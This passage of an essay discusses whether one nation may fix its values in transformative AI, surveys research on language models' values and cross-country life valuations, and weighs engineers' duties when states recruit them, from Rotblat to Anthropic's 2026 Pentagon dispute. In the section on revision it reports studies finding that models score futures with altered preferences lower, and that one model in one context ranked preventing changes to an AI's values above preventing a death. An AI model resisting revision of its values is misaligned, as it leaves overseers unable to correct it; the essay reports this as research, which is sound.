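The calculation requires a common scale, and nobody knows how to build one. A theory that forbids pork absolutely and a theory that weighs pleasure against suffering do not measure wrongness in the same units. One proposal is to rescale the theories so that their scores have the same variance, but this can conflict with other principles of rational choice. Following the calculation can also lead to fanaticism. Someone who gives even a tiny probability to the view that killing an insect is as bad as killing a person might have to organise her whole life around insects.

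Newberry and Ord's alternative is a moral parliament, an idea that Bostrom (2009) described as a metaphor rather than an exact method. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it, so Kira's parliament might have 40 delegates for human welfare and 20 against pork. The delegates bargain and then vote, believing that an option with 10 percent of the votes has a 10 percent chance of winning. This belief gives even a large majority a reason to compromise with small groups, because any votes left for a terrible option seem to give it a chance. In fact the option with the most votes wins, so a fringe view cannot win by chance. A theory on which the stakes are enormous gets no extra delegates, which limits fanaticism.

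Under this method, a parliament with three equally likely theories may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so its choice can depend on which options it happens to compare. Newberry and Ord say the problem disappears if the parliament makes all its decisions at once, but that is far too complicated for a person planning a life. Choosing the values of a very powerful AI would come uncomfortably close to making all decisions at once.

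A government could also hold a moral parliament privately and still choose for everyone. It would assign seats by its own confidence in each theory, so a view that a billion foreigners hold might get none. Their disagreement is some evidence that the government is mistaken, and a shared settlement makes that evidence harder to ignore. Bostrom's common good principle similarly leaves open who decides which ethical ideals are widely shared.

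### How sure a nation would have to be

Suppose, for illustration, that fixing one nation's values in transformative AI scores 100 if those values are right and 10 if they are wrong, while a settlement among many peoples scores 80 either way. If the values are right with probability *p*, acting alone has an expected score of 100*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 10 + 90*p*. This exceeds 80 only if *p* is above about 78 percent. If the settlement scores only 40, the threshold falls to about 33 percent.

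The threshold depends heavily on how much of what people value can survive a compromise. A settlement can offer a people less the more its values concern how other peoples live. If one group wants wilderness and another wants cities, a rich world can give both most of what they want, and a settlement may be worth 80 to each. But no settlement will satisfy two groups that each want everyone on Earth to obey their religion.

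According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill argues that the best future is probably a narrow target that humanity would have to aim at deliberately. A compromise might well miss it, which supports the lower score for a settlement. But a narrow target is also easier for one nation to miss, so that nation should be less confident in its own aim.

The score of 10 for being wrong may be too high. If wrong values led to permanent, large-scale cruelty, −100 might be fairer. The nation would then have to be more than 90 percent sure its values were right to justify rejecting a settlement worth 80, and more than 70 percent sure to justify rejecting one worth 40.

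Finally, *p* depends on engineering as well as ethics. A nation that is 90 percent sure of its values, and 80 percent sure that its engineers can make AI adopt them faithfully, has only a 72 percent chance of getting the right result, which is below the 78 percent it needs in the first case.

We are probably closer to the first case on the many questions that people can answer differently and still live side by side, such as religion, family life and what to do with new wealth. We may be closer to the second when some of the parties are governments that want AI mainly to control their people.

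### The values of present AI systems

Research on today's language models gives some idea of how well anyone controls the values of AI. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two surveys to ten Chinese and ten American models. One has 36 statements about moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity. The other has 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether actions such as divorce or euthanasia are justifiable. The researchers presented each item 20 times in each condition and compared the patterns of answers with those of more than 3,000 Chinese and nearly 2,900 American respondents.

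American and Chinese models both answered more like American respondents than Chinese ones. On the World Values Survey questions, their similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese respondents, on a scale from −1 to 1. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, made little difference. Like the Americans, the models judged homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable, and corporal punishment less justifiable, than Chinese respondents did.

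This happened even though the Chinese government requires Chinese models to reflect socialist values. Haslett and colleagues suspect the causes include the amount of English text on the internet, Chinese companies' training on American models' output, and a standard training method that stresses harmlessness. If so, neither government chose the result. However, the moral concerns survey is an imperfect guide to national differences, since the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to those of individual Chinese respondents.

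Models may differ more on politics than on private morality. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 earlier models to describe 3,991 political figures in six languages, then had each model rate how favourable its descriptions were. American models answering in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably, while Chinese models answering in Chinese did so for Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders. A government that wants AI to favour its rule may therefore find it easier to shape a model's descriptions of politicians than its answers about divorce.

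Newer models contain a fair amount of information about values they do not express by default. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 101 survey questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance between GPT-5.4's answers and those of people in a given country was 0.343 when the model answered in English with no mention of the country. The distance fell only to 0.336 when the researchers said the user came from that country, but to 0.270 when they asked the model to predict what someone there would say. The models did worse on questions about democracy and trust in institutions, which matter a great deal for a political settlement.

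Training on more varied data might help, but *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) attributes the narrow range of values in advanced models to alignment itself. Developers train models to be stable and controllable, and making a model more predictable may also make it less representative.

### How models weigh lives in different countries

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) report more disturbing preferences in *Utility Engineering*. They had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, showing each pair in both orders. They fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome an average score and some random variation, so an outcome with a much higher average score is chosen almost every time. Larger models made more consistent choices and had preferences more like one another's.

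The researchers compared lives by varying the number of people in each outcome and fitting a curve for each country. They then used the curves to calculate how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to one life in another. OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to treat 1 Japanese life as equal to roughly 10 American lives. It also ranked American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. An American company is very unlikely to have chosen this ranking, so if the preference is real, it is a warning that models can acquire values nobody intended.

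GPT-4o's apparent tenfold preference for Japanese lives may not be real. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compared 11 countries using the same model and found a similar bias when the model had to favour one side. When a neutral option was added, GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair of countries. The study averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so it is not an exact replication, but it makes the tenfold figure much harder to believe. A defender of the original method can answer that a real decision may not have a neutral option, for example when a hospital has one ventilator and two patients.

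Khan and colleagues also found that trivial changes to survey questions, such as reversing the order of the answers, often moved models' responses by more than the typical difference between countries. This is a reason to doubt small differences in all these surveys, including the effects of language and nationality that Haslett and colleagues measured.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) tested whether language models' preferences stay the same when the task changes. Five models made more than 1.2 million choices, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed, but about 61 percent of the outcomes moved significantly in at least one comparison between tasks. For the median pair of outcomes, the exchange rate differed by a factor of 2.47 between contexts. The models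 were especially inconsistent about human lives and their own preservation.

Current models therefore have recognisable leanings, often closer to American opinion than to Chinese, but no precise and stable moral code that a government could inspect and approve. A nation that wanted to build its values into AI would have trouble even checking whether it had succeeded. If the matter is left to chance, training data and company decisions set the values, which isn't neutral either.

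### Objections to a shared settlement

Moral uncertainty does not make all values equally good. We can be nearly certain that slavery is wrong, and a government should not treat the question as open just because some people once disagreed. But a nation cannot be this certain about everything it believes. It can insist on the few principles it has overwhelming reason to accept and still leave room for disagreement about how to raise children or whether to extend human life indefinitely.

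Pluralism is also a value, and not everyone shares it. A settlement that lets people choose their own religion is not neutral, because it overrules those who think the state must enforce the true one. It still leaves them free to practise their faith and persuade others, whereas a state that enforced one religion would deny dissenters both freedoms. Aschenbrenner believes in democracy because he doesn't know the right values, and that reason supports a pluralist settlement better than it supports one country choosing for the world.

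A settlement among governments may have to include cruel ones, which would want AI to help them find and punish dissidents. Giving each government an equal say would treat a dictator as representing the people he imprisons. Negotiators could reduce this problem by consulting citizens' groups and exiles, and by refusing to build certain abuses into AI, whatever a government offers in return. They would still need some agreement with the governments that have the computers to run it.

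Such bargains sometimes do more good than either side expects. In the Helsinki Accords of 1975, the Soviet Union won Western acceptance of Europe's borders and in return signed promises about human rights that it had little intention of keeping. Dissidents in Moscow formed a group to publicise its violations, and similar groups appeared elsewhere. The accords did not make Soviet citizens free, and the authorities imprisoned many of the groups' members, but dissidents could now cite promises their own government had signed. If a future AI settlement let a regime detect every dissident group before it formed, this kind of pressure would disappear, and the settlement might deserve a score well below 40.

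Negotiation also takes time, and if a better-governed AI would prevent wars or cure diseases, people die during the delay. Another state might also lock in its own values first. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of this happening while the nation waits for the settlement worth 80, and the result would be worth 10. Waiting is then worth 66 on average, and the nation needs to be only 62 percent sure of its values to act alone. If the chance is 60 percent, waiting is worth 38 and the threshold drops to 31 percent.

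The best argument for one nation choosing alone is that a rival would otherwise lock in worse values. But this assumes that one of them must lock in its values. A nation able to do so before anyone else can probably also stop its rival from doing so, and leave larger questions, such as the meaning of life, open. It can still release a medical AI system while those questions remain unsettled.

### Choosing values without making them permanent

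Any AI system has to act on some values from its first day. Someone must decide whether a medical system may override a patient's wishes or whether a military system may fire without approval. A developer cannot wait for a long reflection to end before answering such questions, but it can ensure that others can change the answers later.

The American constitution of 1787 shows the difference between commitments with and without an end date. The framers compromised with slaveholders by letting states import slaves, and Article V barred any amendment to this clause before 1808. That was a terrible decision, but it had an end date, and Congress banned the trade from the first day it could. Article V also protects each state's equal vote in the Senate unless that state agrees to lose it. This rule has no end date and is still in force. Forethought's *Better Futures* includes explicitly temporary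 commitments among its ways of keeping options open. For AI, such a commitment might be a treaty that lapses after ten years unless its members renew it.

Some rules may need to be very hard to change because they protect people's ability to change other rules. Germany's 1949 constitution forbids amendments that would abolish its basic democratic principles, since an elected government could otherwise use its majority to end elections. An AI system might similarly refuse all orders to silence a country's opposition or rig its votes. Building in this refusal would still entrench a value, and people could be wrong about it too. But it is easier to justify than entrenching a particular religion or economic system, because it leaves people able to discover most of their other mistakes.

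Revision may be technically difficult even if governments agree to it. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave lower scores to futures in which their own preferences had changed, especially their strongest preferences. They do not claim that present models resist such changes, and the result calls for caution because Trhlik and colleagues found that a model's rankings can vary with context. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose in the context of a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions in the context of a video script and for none in the other three contexts. Still, a developer that promises to keep a system open to revision should have to show that revision works.

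A system should not accept every change its owner makes, because whoever controls the owner's government could then change its values for everyone. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly using profiles drawn from US census data and tried to give a model the assembly's preferences. This reduced the model's political bias, but a simulated assembly of Americans has no legitimate claim to represent people in other countries, such as Ghana. If a system will govern matters in many countries, people in those countries need a part in choosing its first values and in revising it later.

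A nation may therefore choose the values of the AI it uses for its own affairs, as long as it respects its citizens' rights and other countries' safety. If it builds a more powerful system before a wider agreement exists, it might also have to make the first choices about that system's values. But it may not make those choices permanent for everyone else, because no government has good grounds to be highly confident in its values, in its engineers and in the claim that no wider agreement could do nearly as well.

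## What scientists and engineers owe when a state recruits them

A government needs skilled scientists and engineers to build transformative AI, and in the United States most of them work for private companies. They have to decide whether to help long before anyone has settled whether supremacy could be justified. They also know things that voters and most officials don't, such as how a system behaves when it fails its tests, so a few of them can make a large difference by joining, leaving or speaking up.

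### Palantir's case for joining

Palantir sells data and AI software to armies, intelligence agencies and immigration authorities. In April 2026 it published *The Technological Republic, in brief*, a 22-point summary of a book by its chief executive, Alex Karp, and its head of corporate affairs, Nicholas Zamiska. Karp and Zamiska argue that because Silicon Valley "owes a moral debt to the country that made its rise possible", its engineers have a duty to take part in national defence. They add that someone will build AI weapons whatever Americans decide, so what matters is who builds them and for what purpose.

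The word "debt" suggests an argument from gratitude. *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures 'harmful' and 'middling'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that the debt refers to a partnership in which government money paid for much of the early research. That history is broadly right, but a benefactor is not entitled to whatever repayment it wants. A doctor whose uncle paid for her training owes him thanks, and probably help when he is ill, but not a false prescription. Engineers can repay the public through taxes, teaching or work on making AI safer. They also owe something to other countries. A British computer scientist invented the World Wide Web at a European laboratory in Switzerland, and taxpayers in India or China paid for the education of many engineers in California.

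Fair play is a better basis for the duty. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that people who benefit from a cooperative scheme should do their share when others have done theirs. Engineers live in safety partly because other people join the army, and Karp and Zamiska appeal to this when they suggest moving away from an all-volunteer force so that everyone shares the risk and cost of war. Nozick objected that benefits nobody asked for can't create duties. If your neighbours take turns entertaining the street over a loudspeaker, you don't owe them a day of your time just because you enjoyed listening. His objection is less convincing for defence, which nearly everyone needs.

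Fair play requires people to carry a fair share of the burden, and a well-paid job at a defence contractor is hardly a burden. The duty also extends only to what the scheme's members need. An engineer may owe fellow citizens a contribution to their defence, as a nationalist would say, without owing them help in making another country, such as Ghana, defenceless.

The claim that someone will build the weapons anyway is an argument from necessity, and states make the same excuse about their rivals. Karp and Zamiska weaken this argument by adding that the weapons' purpose matters, because a recruit then has to know that purpose before agreeing to build them. The purpose they describe is a new era of deterrence built on AI, which falls short of supremacy. They also argue that engineers should build software for the military just as they should build a better rifle for a Marine who asks for one,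 while the country goes on debating whether to fight abroad. This is reasonable for rifles, because Congress can still refuse to start a war after the Marines have them, but much less reasonable for a system that could defeat every other army, since whoever controlled it might no longer need to win the debate.

Palantir profits if engineers and officials accept these arguments, because engineers would then repay their country by doing the kind of work Palantir sells. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Palantir took over Project Maven, a military AI contract that Google gave up in 2018 after its employees protested, and in 2025 it won a $30 million contract without competition to build a system that tracks deportations. *Palantir faces criticism after publishing ideological manifesto* (Gülen, 2026) reports that some critics dismiss the book as "corporate sales material". A hostile blog post, also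 called *The Technological Republic, in brief*, objects that Palantir would make money from the rearmament of Germany and Japan that its chief executive recommends. Soldiers do need good equipment, though, and a company that sells it may sincerely believe in it.

### The race against a German bomb

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool when the Second World War began, joined the Manhattan Project for almost the same reason Karp and Zamiska give. *Leaving Manhatten Project* (2005) quotes his 1985 essay on the decision. He had convinced himself that the only way to stop Germany from using an atomic bomb was for the Allies to have one too and threaten to retaliate. He never thought they should use it, even against Germany. In the same essay he admitted that this reasoning was flawed, because Hitler, facing defeat in his bunker, would probably have ordered the destruction of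 London regardless of the consequences for Germany.

In March 1944, a few weeks after Rotblat reached Los Alamos, he heard an American general say that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, *The Independent* recounts. The Soviet Union was then an ally and was doing most of the fighting against Germany. Rotblat stayed, explaining in an interview quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat* that he couldn't be sure the Germans would not find a shortcut. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had given up its project long before. He writes in *Rotblat Account* that this removed his reason for being there, and he left before Christmas.

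The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the German army started a uranium programme within weeks of the outbreak of war. But in 1942 the army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and the programme shrank to fairly small reactor experiments. The Manhattan Project began in earnest that year. In November 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg that confirmed how little the Germans had done. For most of the project, its scientists were trying to build a bomb before Germany did, when Germany had already given up on building one, and almost none of them could check.

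Rotblat suffered for leaving. According to *Rotblat* (2009), a post on a blog about the history of the scientists' peace movement, security officers compiled a thick file accusing him of spying, and his belongings disappeared on the train home. The officers also forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was going, so his departure could not persuade anyone else to leave.

In his 1985 essay, Rotblat recorded why others stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations were right, and these scientists wanted to put off any debate until after the test. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral doubts and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

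The argument about Japan was a serious moral reason, unlike curiosity or ambition. But most of them had joined for a different reason and adopted this one when the first disappeared. Anyone who joins an AI project to stop China should expect someone to offer a new justification if China turns out not to be racing.

### Protests by Franck, Szilard and Wiener

James Franck, a physicist who had left Germany after Hitler came to power, joined the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory on condition that he could put his views to senior officials before anyone used the bomb. In June 1945 he led a committee of seven scientists who warned that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control and start an arms race. They thought other countries would catch up within a few years, and proposed showing the bomb to foreign observers in a desert or on a barren island.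 Days later, four leading project scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, told the government they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. The Franck Report did not stop the attack, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, within the few years the committee had predicted.

Leo Szilard helped start the American atomic bomb project by drafting Albert Einstein's 1939 warning to President Roosevelt about a German bomb. In July 1945, he and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused detailed public surrender terms. Even then, they wanted Truman to consider the moral responsibilities involved. They sent the petition through official channels, and Truman almost certainly never saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

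By the time of both protests, the first bombs were nearly ready, so the government no longer needed most of the protesters. The scientists had more success after the war. Physics Today's *The early days of Pugwash* describes how many of them formed groups that became the Federation of American Scientists and campaigned for international control of nuclear energy. They did not get it, but they helped persuade Congress in 1946 to put atomic energy under a civilian commission instead of the army.

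Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician who had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns, acted alone when he refused a Boeing researcher's request for a copy of a wartime paper that could help with guided missiles. In his reply, which The Atlantic published in January 1947, he wrote that he did not expect to publish any more work that "may do damage in the hands of irresponsible militarists". He knew the researcher could get the paper from the government, and missile development continued without him. His refusal mainly gave other scientists a public example and kept his later work out of weapons.

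### If someone worse would take the job

Bernard Williams gave the standard example of this excuse in 1973. George, a chemist with young children and poor health, is struggling to find work. An older colleague offers him a decently paid job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that if he refuses, someone without scruples will take the job and advance the research much faster.

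If only consequences matter, George should obviously take the job, because his family gains and the weapons arrive more slowly. Williams doubted that this could be right. He thought each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves, beyond our responsibility for what others do because we didn't stop them. George's opposition to these weapons is also part of who he is, and he cannot be expected to drop it whenever other people's plans change which choice has the best consequences.

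Critics answer that George would be protecting his own conscience while other people suffered the consequences. If his refusal really meant thousands more deaths, it would be hard to admire. But accepting is also awkward in a way that Williams's example leaves out, because George does good only by working more slowly than his replacement would. He has to take a salary for research that he hopes will go badly, and presumably hide this from his colleagues.

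Williams also stipulates that a zealous replacement is waiting, but real recruits rarely know this. A state that offers one engineer very high pay evidently doesn't think the next candidate is just as good. The replacement would also have to leave other work, perhaps on a rival weapons project or on AI safety. And even if a state could easily replace one engineer, it could not quickly replace a thousand.

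### Degrees of complicity and influence from inside

Someone who takes the job may share the blame for what the state does with their work. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor and ethicist, and Robert Goodin reserve the word "complicity" for knowingly contributing to a wrong that other people commit. They express how blameworthy this is roughly as follows:

Blame = (responsibility × badness of the wrong × size of the contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

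Responsibility depends on whether people act voluntarily and on what they know. At its peak in 1944, the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people. Most of them did not know they were building a bomb, so they had almost no responsibility for its use. The size of a contribution depends partly on how essential it is and whether anyone can undo it. People who share the wrongdoer's purpose are more to blame. The physicist Joseph Rotblat knew he was building a bomb, but he never shared the aim of using it.

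Lepora and Goodin don't excuse contributors merely because someone else would have done the same work. A person can be complicit if their contribution could have been essential. But they also think a complicit act can be right. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, many of the killers fled to refugee camps in what was then Zaire, took control of them and diverted the aid. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, withdrew that year because its work was strengthening the killers. Other sections stayed longer because innocent refugees needed doctors. Those who stayed were complicit to some degree, but it is hard to say they were wrong.

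An engineer might similarly join an AI project to make it safer. Take a project with a 2 percent chance of causing a global disaster. If the engineer's work speeds it up enough to add 0.2 percentage points to that risk, and better testing would remove 1 point, then joining lowers the risk only if the chance of persuading managers to test properly is above 20 percent. If a replacement with no interest in safety would have added 0.15 points anyway, joining adds only 0.05, and a 5 percent chance of persuading them is enough. (The numbers are invented.)

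Scientists who are easy to replace can more easily justify joining a project, but they are less likely to change it from inside, because managers have little reason to listen to someone they could quickly replace. People who join with that plan often assume they are easy to replace when they judge the harm they might do, but overlook this and assume the project needs them when they estimate their influence.

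### What AI workers have done

The protests at Google over Project Maven show that collective refusal can change a company's policy without stopping the project. Thousands of employees signed a letter and about a dozen resigned, after which Google dropped the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. Palantir took on the work, and Google withdrew its promise almost seven years later, in 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that 13 former Palantir employees published a letter in 2025 criticising the company's work for the Trump administration.

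Resigning can be expensive. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would handle AGI responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. After press reports about these agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back departing employees' shares, so his refusal reduced the financial risk for others who wanted to speak.

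In July 2026 AI workers launched an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" with more than 1,100 signatories, and it later reached 1,386. Signing is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, so it is weaker evidence of how far each person would go. But a letter lets people who might have thought they were alone see how many others agree, which Rotblat's colleagues could not do. Two months later Amodei published his own call for a slower pace. He gave reasons such as the attack on Hugging Face, so it is hard to say whether the letter influenced him.

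### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 tested whether a whole company could work for a state and still set limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic let them use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not been written with AI in mind.

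On February 24, Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would bar it from defence work, or perhaps invoke a law that could force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept. On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop doing business with the company. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately.

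The Pentagon denied wanting the uses of AI that Anthropic refused to allow. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, who said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. The Pentagon's main objection was about who had authority over military operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over them, and another official, Emil Michael, said the company's leaders had proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time to request exceptions.

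This objection is serious because voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and soldiers can't wait for a supplier's permission mid-battle. But a company that states its limits before a sale takes no power away from the government, which can buy from someone else. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that sides with the Pentagon, grants that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks the Pentagon must be able to demand more certainty from a supplier its missions depend on. The need for certainty is a good reason to choose a different supplier, but a weaker reason to tell contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic.

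Two courts disagreed about the punishment. On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The judge noted that Michael had told Amodei "we are very close here" in contract talks the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under another law by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its speech, prompted the decision. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority also held that this law requires no hostile intent, and that the dissenting judge disagreed.

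The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that criticising the government might now be enough to make a company a supply chain risk. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

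Workers at rival companies sided with Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief from employees of OpenAI and Google in their personal capacities. In the California case, 38 people from the industry warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about AI's dangers.

Anthropic's limits did little to restrict the pursuit of supremacy, though. They protected Americans but not foreigners from mass surveillance, and they did not stop the Pentagon from using Claude to pursue dominance over other countries. Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead militarily. An engineer who objects to national supremacy would have to ask for more than Anthropic did.

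### Terms a recruit could ask for

Before joining a state project, or a company that supplies one, a recruit could ask for four things:

- **A stated aim short of supremacy.** The employer should put in writing what the project is for, such as protecting the nuclear deterrent or keeping pace with a rival, and what would count as enough. Rotblat had such an aim, but the people running the project had never agreed to it.
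- **A condition for leaving, fixed in advance.** It might be evidence that the rival has no comparable programme, or an order to ignore a failed safety test. Someone independent also has to tell the staff when it occurs. Rotblat's reason for staying had disappeared about two years before he heard about it.
- **A way to dissent that reaches someone able to stop the project.** Franck negotiated this before he joined, but it helped him little because he used it so late. Regular reviews from the start would work better, and members of Congress from both parties could hear objections to secret work.
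- **Protection for people who speak out.** They should be able to tell colleagues why they object or leave, without losing their savings or facing an investigation for disloyalty. They would still have to keep weapon designs and the names of spies secret.

The employer may refuse all of this, but states sometimes bargain with people they need. The Manhattan Project normally required its scientists to be American or British citizens, but it waived the rule for Rotblat, who wanted to remain Polish. Recruits have the most power before they join, especially if many of them ask for the same terms. A recruit has good reason to suspect that an employer is seeking supremacy if it won't deny this in writing.

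### Citizens, foreign staff and executives

Citizens have the strongest duty to help with defence, because they owe one another protection and share its benefits. They also have more ways to object. An American engineer can vote, write to Congress and campaign for a treaty, and should do so both while working on the project and after leaving it. If the project is clearly defensive and properly tested, and the country has few people able to do the work, refusing may need more justification than joining.

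An Indian engineer at an American laboratory owes her employer honest work and owes everyone a duty not to cause serious harm. She doesn't owe the United States patriotic service, and she may be helping to build a system that could leave her own country defenceless. Protesting is also riskier for her, because if she loses her job, she usually has about 60 days to find another visa sponsor, change her status or leave. We should therefore blame her less for staying silent than we would blame a citizen with savings, and colleagues who can speak more safely should raise her concerns for her.

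Executives have the heaviest duties. They choose which contracts to accept and can refuse on behalf of thousands of people, so by Lepora and Goodin's measure their contribution is much larger than any one engineer's. An executive who conceals a project's purpose from staff also takes on responsibility that they would have shared had they known.

Company executives have no more right to rule than generals do. They should state their limits openly before signing a contract, rather than build hidden controls into a system that a government believes it commands. If a government asks them to help it gain supremacy, they should refuse and be prepared to lose the business. They should also tell their employees what the government asked for, as far as the law allows, because it may ask the same of the next company those employees join.
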